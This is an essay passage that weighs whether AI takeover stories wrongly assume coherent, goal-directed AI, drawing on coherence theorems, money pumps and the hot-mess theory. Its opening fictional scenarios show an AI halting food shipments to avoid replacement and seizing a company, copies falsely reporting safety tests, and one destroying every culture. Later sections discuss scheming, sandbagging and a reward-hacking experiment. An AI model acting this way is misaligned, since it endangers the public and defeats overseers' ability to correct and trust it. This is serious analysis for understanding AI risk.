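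That spring the board votes to replace the AI with a newer model, as the AI expected. Shipments stop for nine days, and then the AI offers to resume them if it gets control of the company and a promise that nobody will retrain it. Governments agree, intending to go back on the deal once they have another source of food. The AI makes sure they never do. People continue to eat well, but each year they have less say over anything the AI cares about.

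In the second telling, the AI is just as skilled, but each copy's goals depend on its recent work and on luck. Some copies want the programme to grow, others want to please the board, and a few become preoccupied with the colour of the yeast. In the first month, one copy tells the board that it wants a bigger budget and would rather not be retrained, and engineers adjust its instructions. Other copies report safety tests they never ran. When staff notice, they ask again and usually get a correct report.

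In the third year, a copy approves a new yeast because a second copy has vouched for it. The second copy vouched for it because the first seemed about to approve it. The company ships the yeast to forty factories, where it sometimes makes a toxin in warm weather. One copy orders a recall, but another sees empty shelves and cancels it. A third, sorry about the poisonings, tries to make amends by destroying every culture in the company's freezers, including the safe ones. Eleven thousand people die, and several countries run short of food. The copies are still sending contradictory orders when somebody cuts the power.

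The second version of the story is invented, but similar failures have happened on a small scale with real AI agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents reinforced each other's flawed reasoning, and agents trying to make up for a wrong sometimes couldn't tell when they had done enough.

The coherent AI leaves an almost clean record, the same one a loyal AI would have left, while the inconsistent AI gives dozens of warnings in its first year and the staff get used to them. Hägele and colleagues observe that running a model again often fixes such inconsistent failures. That is convenient for users, but the staff take each successful retry as a sign that the fault was minor.

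Chance matters much more in the second story, so a forecaster could predict the ending of the first but only a range of endings for the second. If the first story ran a hundred times, the product might be a mould or the crisis might come in year six, but the AI would keep adjusting its plan and would end up in charge in most runs. Most runs of the second story would probably end with a wasted budget or a recall that worked, and whether anyone died would depend on which copy happened to read which message.

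The first story also has a culprit. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that AI agents already make their own decisions to promote their own goals, and that people don't perfectly control either. A court could apply this to the first story fairly easily, because a shared goal connects the 2,000 copies and explains what they did. In the second story, one copy approved the yeast, another vouched for it and a third cancelled the recall, but none of them meant to poison anyone. Investigators would probably end up asking why the staff kept rerunning false reports and why the board had no safety tests of its own.

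Only the first telling ends in a takeover, yet far fewer people die in it. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says that catastrophe could come from AI systems that strategically pursue dangerous goals or from systems that make "more innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations". Removing the stable goal changes the kind of disaster the company causes, but may not make it smaller.

### Why a writer would choose one goal anyway

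The first telling was also easier to write. An author who knows the AI's goal can work out its next move by asking which option would serve that goal best, and readers can check the answer. In the second telling, the author had to invent each move separately. A reader could reasonably find the events with the freezers far-fetched, since nothing earlier in the story made them likely.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom named part of this problem good-story bias. He argued that if films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. His example was the lack of films in which humanity goes extinct with no warning and nothing replaces it. Such an ending might be much more likely than one in which heroes beat back an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. He advised giving more credence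 to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

It isn't clear whether good-story bias leads people to overestimate the risk of AI takeover. A secret plot by a brilliant machine is dramatic, but people win in Bostrom's example of an overrated story, and in most takeover plots they lose, sometimes within hours and without a fight. The same paper lists the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct in rough order of probability, and a badly programmed superintelligence is fourth. Given a mathematical problem, it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom also thought that correcting for the bias might raise the total risk, because we would assign more probability to boring disasters. A critic can therefore use good-story bias against the plot, but it doesn't provide much reassurance.

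Readers also like an antagonist with a motive. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus compares takeover scenarios to thrillers about a frail mastermind who works entirely through accomplices. He complains that only the humans in these scenarios encounter what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the many obstacles that disrupt plans in the real world. Elkus's counterexample is Vladimir Putin, who planned the invasion of Ukraine with a small circle and relied on informants who told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Elkus would prefer a black comedy in which a would-be Skynet simulates its conquest and decides to buy a social media company instead, after finding that swindlers cheat it, other AIs have faked much of its data, and elderly homeowners block its attempts to buy property.

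Elkus concedes that none of this refutes the scenarios. His objection is also more about the AI's success than its coherence, because an AI with one perfectly stable goal could still trust a bad informant. But the objection does show how much a plot gains from a villain who never gets confused.

Academic authors may feel the same pull. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that humanlike and speculative pictures of AI prevailed. Many papers presented humans and machines as competitors, and one included the prediction that AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its own mortality. Few contained much discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. The reviewers studied how papers define AI and imagine its future but didn't count how many assume one stable goal, so the review supports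 the point about antagonists better than the point about coherence.

### Amodei's objection

In his essay, Amodei rejects two positions. One is that AI could never turn on people, because companies train it to do what people ask. The other is that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. The second argument, as he describes it, is that an AI trained on a huge variety of tasks learns that power helps with most of them and applies this lesson to the world at large. Amodei thinks people who hold this view mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He says one of the argument's hidden assumptions is that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, calculating way.

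Amodei's evidence is what Anthropic's researchers have seen in their own models. Models learn first from human writing, where they pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas". Later training seems mostly to select among these instead of installing a new goal. It can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model needn't work out its methods, including seizing power, from the goal alone. Amodei mentions further assumptions in a footnote but doesn't discuss them. He thinks that together they should make people less worried about the standard story and more worried about behaviour nobody has anticipated.

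Amodei still worries about takeover. He argues that models misbehave in many strange ways, and that some of this behaviour will be coherent, persistent and destructive. An AI trained on science fiction might come to expect AIs to rebel, and then rebel itself. It might decide that people deserve extermination because they eat animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game and has to eliminate the other players to win, or it might develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a human. Amodei says that none of these is exactly power-seeking, but that all of them "entail coherent, destructive behavior". He also imagines an AI that seeks power because it likes being an evil mastermind, regardless of what its schemes would achieve.

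So Amodei drops the single narrow goal but keeps much of the coherence. In his examples, the AI that thinks it is in a game could hide, organise its copies and wait for the right moment as well as any paperclip maximizer, although it might have no plans for the world after winning. A paranoid AI would have trouble at the second of the five steps, because it would presumably suspect its own copies. A persona can also make an AI's behaviour coherent. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude, the company's AI, cheated on training tasks after being told not to, apparently decided that it was a "bad person", and went on to misbehave in other ways consistent with that persona. The researchers solved this by telling it that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the tasks.

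Amodei doesn't say who holds the view he criticises, which annoyed some of the people he seemed to have in mind.

### Which replies save the plot?

Yudkowsky denied that the number of goals matters. He and others talked about an AI that wants one thing, he wrote, because the mechanics are easier to explain that way, and an AI that wants a hundred things would bring about the same results. His example adds up three products, with *p* paperclips, *s* staples and *c* giant clocks:

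U = 2*p* + 3*s* + 1000*c*

Suppose a maximizer's utility function values a paperclip at 2, a staple at 3 and a clock at 1,000. A gram of steel makes one paperclip or one staple, and a clock takes a tonne. A tonne of steel is then worth 2,000,000 as paperclips, 3,000,000 as staples and 1,000 as a clock, so the maximizer makes only staples and tries to get all the steel it can. If extra staples gradually lost their value, it would move on to paperclips and still try to get all the steel.

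This answers the words "single" and "narrow" well, but it answers "coherent" less well, because it assumes that the numbers 2, 3 and 1000 stay fixed and that every copy uses them. An AI whose copies disagreed about the numbers, or changed them from week to week, would be in the same position as the second yeast company. The staples example also suggests that Amodei's description was less unfair than his critics claimed, since this AI with three goals looks quite monomaniacal from the outside.

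Another reply is that the maximizer is an idealization, like a frictionless surface in a physics problem. Soares writes that he never meant to claim that any practical AI would be neatly organised around one objective. He says the thought experiment he sometimes describes, about building an AI that maximizes diamonds, is meant to make researchers notice how hard it is to organise a mind around any one goal. An idealization is useful if its conclusions still roughly hold in realistic cases. The warning that capable AIs will compete with people for resources probably does. The plot's long wait for the right moment holds up much less well, since a modest spread in the copies' judgment was enough to bring the attack forward by 160 days.

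A scenario can also portray the most dangerous case on purpose. Carlsmith concentrates on schemers because they would actively work against human efforts to detect them, and he says he would feel substantially better about AI risk if he learned that current kinds of training don't produce them. He allows for mixed motives. An AI might want high marks partly for their own sake and partly as a route to power, like an employee who enjoys good reviews and also needs the salary. He would consider such an AI enough of a schemer to worry about if it fakes good behaviour on tests, would support a takeover long after the current episode, and deliberately does poor work to weaken human control.

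Planning for the worst case is a reasonable way to prepare for trouble, but a worst case is little evidence of how likely the plot is. Writers who give their scenario dates need a further argument that the events are likely. Amodei's own position has the same limit. He says that nobody needs a specific story to see that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control make a dangerous combination, which supports only a warning. Mowshowitz found this claim extremely modest.

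One could defend the plot by replying that people have argued for coherence as a conclusion, so Amodei was wrong to call it a hidden assumption. Mowshowitz grants that today's models are psychologically complicated, but he thinks the complications are ways of coping with limited abilities and expects them to disappear as those limits do. Soares likewise expects the first minds that people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clear goal inside. He thinks that by the time such a mind is fully superintelligent, it will have resolved its inner tensions and will act as if it had one particular goal. A commenter doubted this, arguing that humans are generally intelligent and their goals have stayed messy.

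Steven Byrnes argues for a similar conclusion in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence). He says that only two explanations of how AI does difficult things work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that bring about outcomes it wants, or it imitates people who already know what to do. He thinks an AI that searches is ruthless by default, because a search for whatever works will also turn up lying and theft. He thinks today's language models mostly imitate, and he agrees that they aren't ruthless. But he thinks imitation can't lead all the way to superintelligence, so developers will eventually turn to search, whether by changing language models or by replacing them.

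One reader objected that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards models for results, so imitation may explain less of what models can do than Byrnes thinks. The reader also suggested that a model built on imitation might keep something like human social instincts while it learned to pursue goals. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years. For them to invent new sciences, he argued, something would have to sort good ideas from bad by their consequences, and this sorting would eventually outweigh whatever the models had first learned from people.

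If Soares and Byrnes are right, the AI would be coherent by the end of the story, when it is superintelligent. But the plot depends on the AI being coherent earlier, when people can still retrain it or switch it off and so it has to hide. Soares does say that even a messy AI will usually seem to pursue some objective, insofar as it can force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, but most of the plot happens before the AI can do that.

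## Do coherence arguments show that a capable AI must be a maximizer?

People who expect AI to become coherent often argue that an incoherent AI would keep throwing away things it wants, and that a capable AI wouldn't put up with this. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traced this coherence argument to a 2007 paper by Omohundro and found versions of it in more than a dozen papers, posts and talks. In full, it runs roughly like this:

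1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function will, in some situation, accept a loss that it could have avoided.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will not accept avoidable losses.
3. So a sufficiently capable AI will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility.
4. An agent that maximizes expected utility will gather resources, resist being shut down and protect its goal from change.
5. So a sufficiently capable AI will do these things, and will be dangerous to people who want something else.

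The conclusions follow from the premises, but critics have challenged every premise. An agent suffers an "avoidable loss" here when it follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

### Three cents

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with C. A trader offers B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent, then C for A and a cent. The agent accepts all three trades, so it has C again and is three cents poorer. After a thousand rounds it has lost thirty dollars. It could have kept C and all its money by refusing every trade.

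This trader relies on the agent not looking ahead. Suppose the agent knows that exactly these three offers are coming, and that the trader will leave as soon as it refuses one. The agent can predict that once it has A it will pay to get C, so accepting the second offer means ending up with C and being three cents poorer. It would rather keep B, so it accepts the first offer and refuses the second. It has then paid one cent for something it prefers to C, and has avoided the money pump even though its preferences are still circular.

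Philosophers therefore try to build money pumps that work even on an agent that knows every trade in advance. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book presents a pump for each condition an agent must meet to count as a maximizer.

### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out those conditions in the 1940s. They imagined an agent choosing between lotteries, in which each possible outcome has a known probability. If the outcomes are a day in Rome, a day in Lisbon and a day at home, their four axioms come to this:

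- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it ranks Rome at least as high as Lisbon, and Lisbon at least as high as home, it ranks Rome at least as high as home.
- Independence: if it prefers Rome to Lisbon, it also prefers a coin toss between Rome and home to a coin toss between Lisbon and home. The part that the two lotteries share makes no difference.
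- Continuity: no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If it prefers Rome to Lisbon and Lisbon to home, it will give up Lisbon for a gamble on Rome when the risk of staying home is small enough, but not when the risk is large enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The utilities can be worked out from the agent's preferences between gambles. Suppose Rome has a utility of 1 and home has a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between Lisbon for certain and a 70% chance of Rome with home otherwise, then Lisbon has a utility of 0.7. A coin toss between Lisbon and home therefore has an expected utility of 0.35, so the agent will prefer it to a 30% chance of Rome with home otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.3.

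The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes the theorem as a compact way to write down preferences. Ten possible outcomes give 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to predict every choice.

People often break these axioms. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. With amounts in millions, the first preference requires

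0.11 × U(1) > 0.10 × U(5) + 0.01 × U(0)

and the second requires exactly the opposite, so no utility function fits both. The culprit is independence, because the two problems differ only in an 89% chance that both options share.

The theorem gives the conditions for being a maximizer. It doesn't involve traders or losses, so it doesn't show that an agent loses anything by breaking those conditions. The money pump arguments are meant to show that.

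### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah's objection is to the step from maximizing utility to dangerous behaviour. Imagine a robot that lies on the floor twitching, with its motors wired to a random number generator. Let *h*\* be the complete history of the world that actually occurs, including every twitch, and define

U(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*, and 0 otherwise

The robot could not have scored higher on U, so it is a perfect maximizer of U. But it doesn't gather resources or resist being unplugged. If somebody unplugs it on Tuesday, then *h*\* is a history in which that happens. We can construct a utility function in the same way for any behaviour. Unless something limits which utility functions an AI might have, we can't infer anything about what it will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility.

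The trick also makes sense of an agent caught in a money pump. Setting out Shah's argument, Grace compares the agent to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip. The agent that traded C for B, B for A and A for C may likewise have wanted to own each item for a while. We can call its trades a loss only if we assume it cares about which item it ends up with.

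By contrast, an AI that tried to make as many twitches as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to protect its power supply and perhaps to stockpile spare motors. Both machines satisfy the axioms, so the danger must come from the kind of thing the AI cares about.

One objection to Shah was that a machine with a chosen response to every possible history would need a look-up table larger than the physical universe. Shah answered that a random number generator and some motors would be enough. This answers the objection, but such a robot would be of little use. Shah agrees, and he expects people to build goal-directed AIs. He says this expectation comes from what people want and how they train AIs, not from the axioms.

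A defender of the coherence argument later replied that training settles the question, because developers grade an AI on its results, so a preference for going in circles would lower its score and wouldn't survive. Another participant accepted this as a good reason to expect AIs to care about outcomes, but noted that it was an extra premise that earlier versions of the argument had tended to leave out.

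### A clinic or a park

Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that an agent without a utility function must sometimes accept an avoidable loss. He checked the theorems that people usually cite for this claim and found that none of them establishes it.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that meet certain axioms fit a utility function | Any connection to losses |
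| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Both losses and preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some set of probabilities | A reason why preferences must be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

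The weak point is completeness. An agent that has to choose will choose something, but it can still lack a preference, in one of two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and still prefer neither after you add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one can't have a utility function.

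Suppose a town lets an AI decide what to build on an empty site. The AI prefers a clinic that opens in May to the same clinic opening in June, but it has no preference between a park and either clinic. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the park the same number as each clinic while giving the May clinic a higher number than the June one.

The AI has already approved the May clinic when a developer suggests a park instead. It has no preference between the two, so it may agree. The developer then suggests replacing the park with the June clinic, and again it may agree. If it agrees both times, it has followed a dominated strategy, because the town gets its clinic in June when it could have had it in May.

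But the AI didn't have to say yes both times. Thornley proposes a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Once the AI has given up the May clinic, this policy rules out the June clinic, so the AI keeps the park. The AI has no preference between the park and the June clinic, so keeping the park doesn't go against its preferences.

The policy never forces an agent that looks ahead to take something it likes less. Suppose turning down the May clinic would leave the AI with only the June clinic, which the policy would then forbid, and a rubbish dump, which the AI likes even less than the June clinic. Both options are worse than the May clinic, so an AI that looked ahead would not turn the May clinic down. The proof of this assumes that the agent knows what offers are coming and that its preferences, where it has them, are transitive.

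A reader found a problem with the policy when chance is involved. If an agent turns down $10 for a 90% chance of $100, loses, and is then offered $9, the policy forbids it from accepting because $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down. Thornley agreed that this was silly and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

John Wentworth suggested a simpler policy of trading only for something strictly better. This would protect the May clinic from the developer, but the AI would also miss some improvements. If it could swap the May clinic for the park and then the park for a clinic that opens in April, it would refuse the first swap and never get the April clinic.

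Gustafsson describes a money pump meant to exploit even careful agents with gaps. It relies on the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options that are still open. By that principle, the May clinic shouldn't affect the choice between the park and the June clinic, because it is no longer available. Thornley replies that the coherence argument is a prediction about what AIs will do, not a theory of what is rational. An AI with a memory may well take past offers into account, particularly if that protects it from losses.

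### Can anyone repair the theorem?

Yudkowsky had never rested his case on a single theorem. He described the results as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and was impressed that so many ways of defining waste lead back to expected utility. In reply to Thornley, he also offered to supply the missing proof. Whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. This would establish completeness, and the complete class theorem would then complete the proof. The method would work on many agents, but not on one that follows Thornley's policy.

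Yudkowsky then brought up a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. He asked for an example of something powerful that neither is a maximizer nor follows dominated strategies, and he pointed out that turning down free money is also a loss. Thornley answered that a rock can be treated as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences could be arbitrarily powerful. Another reader added that having no preference between an apple and a banana wouldn't stop an agent from trading its apple for a banana and $10,000. These answers establish that such an agent is possible, but not whether anyone's training methods would produce one, which may be what Yudkowsky most wanted to know.

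Several readers argued that Thornley's policy makes an agent complete in practice. Once the town's AI has turned down the May clinic for the park, it will always choose the park over the June clinic, which looks like a preference to an observer. Thornley accepted that enough choices of this kind would close every gap in the agent's preferences, but said that this might take a very long time or never happen. For example, after turning down the May clinic, the AI might still have no preference between the park and an April clinic.

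One reader tried to save the theorem in a weaker form. Perhaps an agent with gaps acts as if it had several utility functions, rolled a die to pick one before the first offer, and then stuck to it. The town's AI might have these two:

| | May clinic | June clinic | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function that favours health | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Function that favours recreation | 5 | 4 | 10 |

Both functions rank the May clinic above the June clinic, but they disagree about the park. Whichever function the AI picks, it ends up with the May clinic or the park, never the June clinic. Thornley thought this sounded right and roughly matched an already published theorem. But an agent like this resembles a committee more than a single maximizer, and if the committee's members disagree about a lot, the agent may behave very differently from a single maximizer. In 2024 Thornley proposed deliberately giving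 AIs incomplete preferences so that they wouldn't resist shutdown.

The weakest part of Thornley's case is the assumption that an agent can foresee the offers it will get. Another reader compared this to claiming that you can always win at chess if you know your opponent's moves. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C. If someone then unexpectedly offers to sell it B for a cent, and after that A for another cent, it will pay two cents for A, which it could have had for nothing. Thornley has become less confident that foresight is a fair assumption when predicting what advanced AIs will do, and he allows that AIs may have a reason to become transitive. He also points out that complete preferences don't protect an agent from surprises, since an ordinary maximizer can turn down a good offer because it wrongly expects a better one.

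Thornley is right that the theorem people had been citing doesn't exist. How much this matters depends on how significant an AI's departures from the axioms are. One critic imagined an extremely powerful AI that satisfies every axiom except in one trivial matter that never comes up. It would have no utility function, but it would be just as dangerous as a maximizer. An AI with no preference about whether people shut it down would be a much more important exception.

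### A push towards coherence

Grace thinks the debate has focused too much on what coherence logically implies. Even if the arguments don't rule out any behaviour, they may make some kinds of behaviour more likely. An agent might notice and fix its own conflicts, its makers might fix them, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors.

Grace's example is an assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week and still can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant wants you to have a good membership and to keep your money, but weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to change. This is true even if an observer could explain its behaviour by saying that it wanted exactly this series of purchases, or that it enjoys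 agreeing to things.

To show that what goes on inside can matter, Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting in the car. The other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

Grace also expects agents that become more coherent to keep goals close to the ones they started with. If an agent will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. Once it settles, it will waste less and so have more effect on the world. By contrast, a company that keeps changing its chief executive might expand into textiles one week and abandon them the next, and it will achieve little. So the twitching robot is possible, but an agent that started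 out caring about money or points is unlikely to turn into one.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page from the research project AI Impacts, concludes that advanced AI needn't be coherent, but that there is some pressure in that direction if the AI is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and mentions that humans still fail Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years. A reader of Grace's essay suggested that an agent that keeps losing money to one trader could easily relieve the pressure by learning to avoid that trader instead of changing its preferences.

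In the discussion under Grace's essay, Richard Ngo raised the more basic problem that nobody can say what it means for a real agent to be internally coherent. Grace distinguishes an agent's preferences from its behaviour, but defines preferences in a footnote by the agent's tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes. If preferences are just patterns of behaviour, Shah's twitching robot again counts as a maximizer.

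Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game, which a character loses with each injury until it dies at zero. You could prove theorems about health points, and they are related to real health. Kokotajlo replied that an argument that sensible triage must use something like health points would be a huge advance for doctors. Ngo agreed about triage, but said that no one should design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points. A liver's designer has to understand cells and metabolism, and in Ngo's view someone designing an AI similarly has to understand its concepts, instincts and desires.

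Even if Ngo is right, there could still be pressure towards coherence. The gym example is convincing, but only because Grace can tell us what the assistant really wants. People have to infer a neural network's goals, usually from its answers to questions, and it is harder to predict what the network would become if it resolved its conflicts.

Shah and Grace disagreed less than they had thought. Both accept that an agent with weak goals may come under pressure to have stronger ones. Shah doubts whether intelligence alone gives an AI any goals. He wasn't sure that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could accurately be said to care about anything.

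The pressure towards coherence might also stop before it produces a maximizer. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards various goals without maximizing a utility function. For example, an AI that fills shifts at a hospital might phone nurses, offer bonuses and rearrange holidays. It might learn not to pay twice for the same shift, but never consider taking over the nursing schools, although that would help. Its employer would have little reason to want it to go further, and a money pump wouldn't push it further either, because an agent can stop wasting what it has without wanting control of everything else. It isn't clear that pseudo-agents would share a maximizer's interest in controlling the world.

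### The argument from long plans

Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* doesn't depend on any of these theorems. It starts from what a powerful AI would be able to do, such as run an innovative company for years or invent a new field of science. An AI wouldn't do these things by chance. If a plan has fifty steps and one option in ten works at each step, choosing at random would succeed once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Byrnes accepts only two explanations for how the AI finds the right actions, imitation and search.

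A long plan also seems to require the AI to keep wanting the same outcome. If a project takes 500 decisions and the AI has a 1% chance of switching to a different goal at each one, it will keep its original goal to the end less than 1% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it will keep that goal about 61% of the time. These figures assume that a single lapse ruins the project. People finish long projects despite frequent lapses because they have notes, deadlines and colleagues, so an AI might manage with much less consistency than these figures imply.

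Byrnes claims that an AI can be ruthless without being a perfect maximizer. It can make plenty of mistakes and still treat other people and their rules as obstacles or tools. Search tends to corrupt even decent goals. If developers try to teach an AI that lying is bad by punishing it whenever they catch it lying, it may learn only that getting caught is bad. In *Foom and doom 2*, Byrnes says Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to care only about consequences by default, and he thinks this expectation underlies Yudkowsky's belief in utility maximizers. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had never said anything quite so strong.

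Humans are a counterexample. They carry out long plans and have built a civilization, but most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes thinks that human brains learn by searching for what works, and that evolution made people kinder by giving them an unusual set of rewards, which we experience as social instincts. He adds that some sociopaths are highly capable, so competence doesn't guarantee kindness. The human case gives him some hope that a similar design is possible for AI, but he says nobody knows how to build it.

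Some of Byrnes's critics think language models may already have what they need to avoid becoming ruthless. In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one critic expected that developers could train a model to have a good character, and that this character would survive as the model became an excellent scientist or entrepreneur. The critic thought the chance of success was better than even, but was less certain about superintelligence.

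Byrnes doubted that the model's character would last if it went on learning by itself for long enough. He imagined thousands of clever people who have never heard of linear algebra trying to invent it in relays, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. He thought they would fail however good the notes were, because it takes longer than an hour to absorb a new set of ideas well enough to add to them. A language model that relied on written notes would, he argued, have the same trouble. It would therefore have to keep changing its own network, and selecting those changes by their results would gradually wear away its character.

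The critic answered that people also learn from results without losing their values. They set a smaller goal, get better at achieving it, and often notice if it has led them away from what they care about. That seems a good reply to the claim that learning from consequences must make an AI ruthless, but it assumes the AI would notice the drift and want to correct it. Byrnes expects this ability to change along with everything else.

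### What can a storyteller take from these arguments?

In the previous section, the yeast company's AI hid its aim for two years and took control in the fourth year. Money pumps are a good reason to assume that suppliers can't keep cheating the AI with the same trick, but they aren't a reason to assume that it wants power. If the AI satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, their theorem shows that a single set of numbers can sum up everything it wants, but Shah's robot satisfies those axioms too.

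Thornley's argument allows for an AI that runs the company very well but has no preference about whether the board replaces it. Such an AI would have no need to hide, so the story's plot would no longer work.

Grace's argument supports stories in which an AI begins with conflicting drives and becomes more single-minded, as Sable does on one reading and as Agent-4 does when it designs its successor. The argument doesn't establish how fast this happens, and if the change is slow, the AI might not become single-minded in time for the plot.

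The argument from long plans comes closest to supporting the takeover plots, but it applies only once the story is under way. If an AI has spent four years deliberately making 600 million people depend on it, readers can safely infer that it kept steering towards something during those years. But because they inferred its coherence from its success, they can't then use that coherence to show that an AI would succeed, or even try. The inference also covers only the plan itself, so the AI might be entirely consistent in its plans for yeast and still have no idea what to do with the world afterwards.

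## What does the hot-mess theory claim, and what do its measurements show?

In a 2023 essay, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein looked at capable agents that already exist, whereas arguments about money pumps and long plans concern what a capable agent would have to be like. He noted that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, pursue inconsistent goals, change them over time and constantly sabotage themselves. Language models seemed to him to have the same problem. When one did something unexpected, it was usually just ill-conceived, and a slightly different prompt or random seed might have changed the result. The model was almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of its instructions.

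Sohl-Dickstein generalized this into the hot-mess theory, which is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. The theory challenges the idea that a superintelligent AI would also be supercoherent, by which he meant far more coherent than any human or human institution. A paperclip maximizer has to be both superintelligent and supercoherent. He doubted that the two go together, because pursuing only one well-defined goal is a severe constraint, and he expected it to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

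### Fourteen scientists and an oak tree

There was no accepted way to measure intelligence or coherence across people, animals and machines, so Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 scientists he knew for their opinions. Most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. According to Hägele and colleagues, who later reprinted the survey, four of the scientists each listed one kind of entity: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people or institutions. The lists contained 60 entities in total. Five scientists ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked them by coherence. One person both wrote a list and ranked intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters his hypothesis.

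One set of raters ranked entities by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Within each group of entities (living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models), those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Raters also judged machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures ranked as equally intelligent.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thought the trend was strong enough to hold despite this, but the disagreement made him suspicious of what he had measured, and he called the survey a pilot experiment. A reader who went through the data also found an oddity in the intelligence rankings, where only two of the five raters had placed GPT-3 above an oak tree.

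One reader objected that the coherence rankings may favor things whose behavior is easy to describe. An oak tree seems more coherent than a rat because a simple description covers most of what it does, yet a thirsty rat in a box might pull a lever that dispenses water, and an oak wouldn't. Sohl-Dickstein similarly worried that crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because people understand less of what crows do. Another reader thought that having more options makes mistakes look messier. We think a person who runs the heater with the window open is muddled, but if a thermostat does it, we think only that thermostats can't close windows.

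The choice of organizations may by itself have created a negative correlation between intelligence and coherence. Suppose every organization has unrelated scores from 1 to 10 for intelligence and coherence, and becomes well known only if the two add up to at least 12. A well-known organization with an intelligence of 3 must then have a coherence of 9 or 10, while one with an intelligence of 10 can have any coherence from 2 upwards. The smarter well-known organizations would therefore be less coherent on average, though this isn't true of organizations in general. The reader who raised this problem didn't think it explained the rankings of plants and animals.

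The question also mixed three senses of coherence: how well a single fixed utility function explained an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the first two make people think of something that wants one specific thing. A thermostat will score higher than Google on that test, but only because a more intelligent agent can pursue more goals, and more complicated ones. The third sense concerns whether an agent's parts work against each other, which is closer to what would spoil a secret plot. Another commenter thought the raters had noticed something real, and agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though far more capable.

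The survey is weak evidence about how AI will behave because it had six raters, who disagreed about what they were rating. Some readers thought it irrelevant in any case, because a powerful enough agent can do great harm without being coherent.

### From opinions to counts

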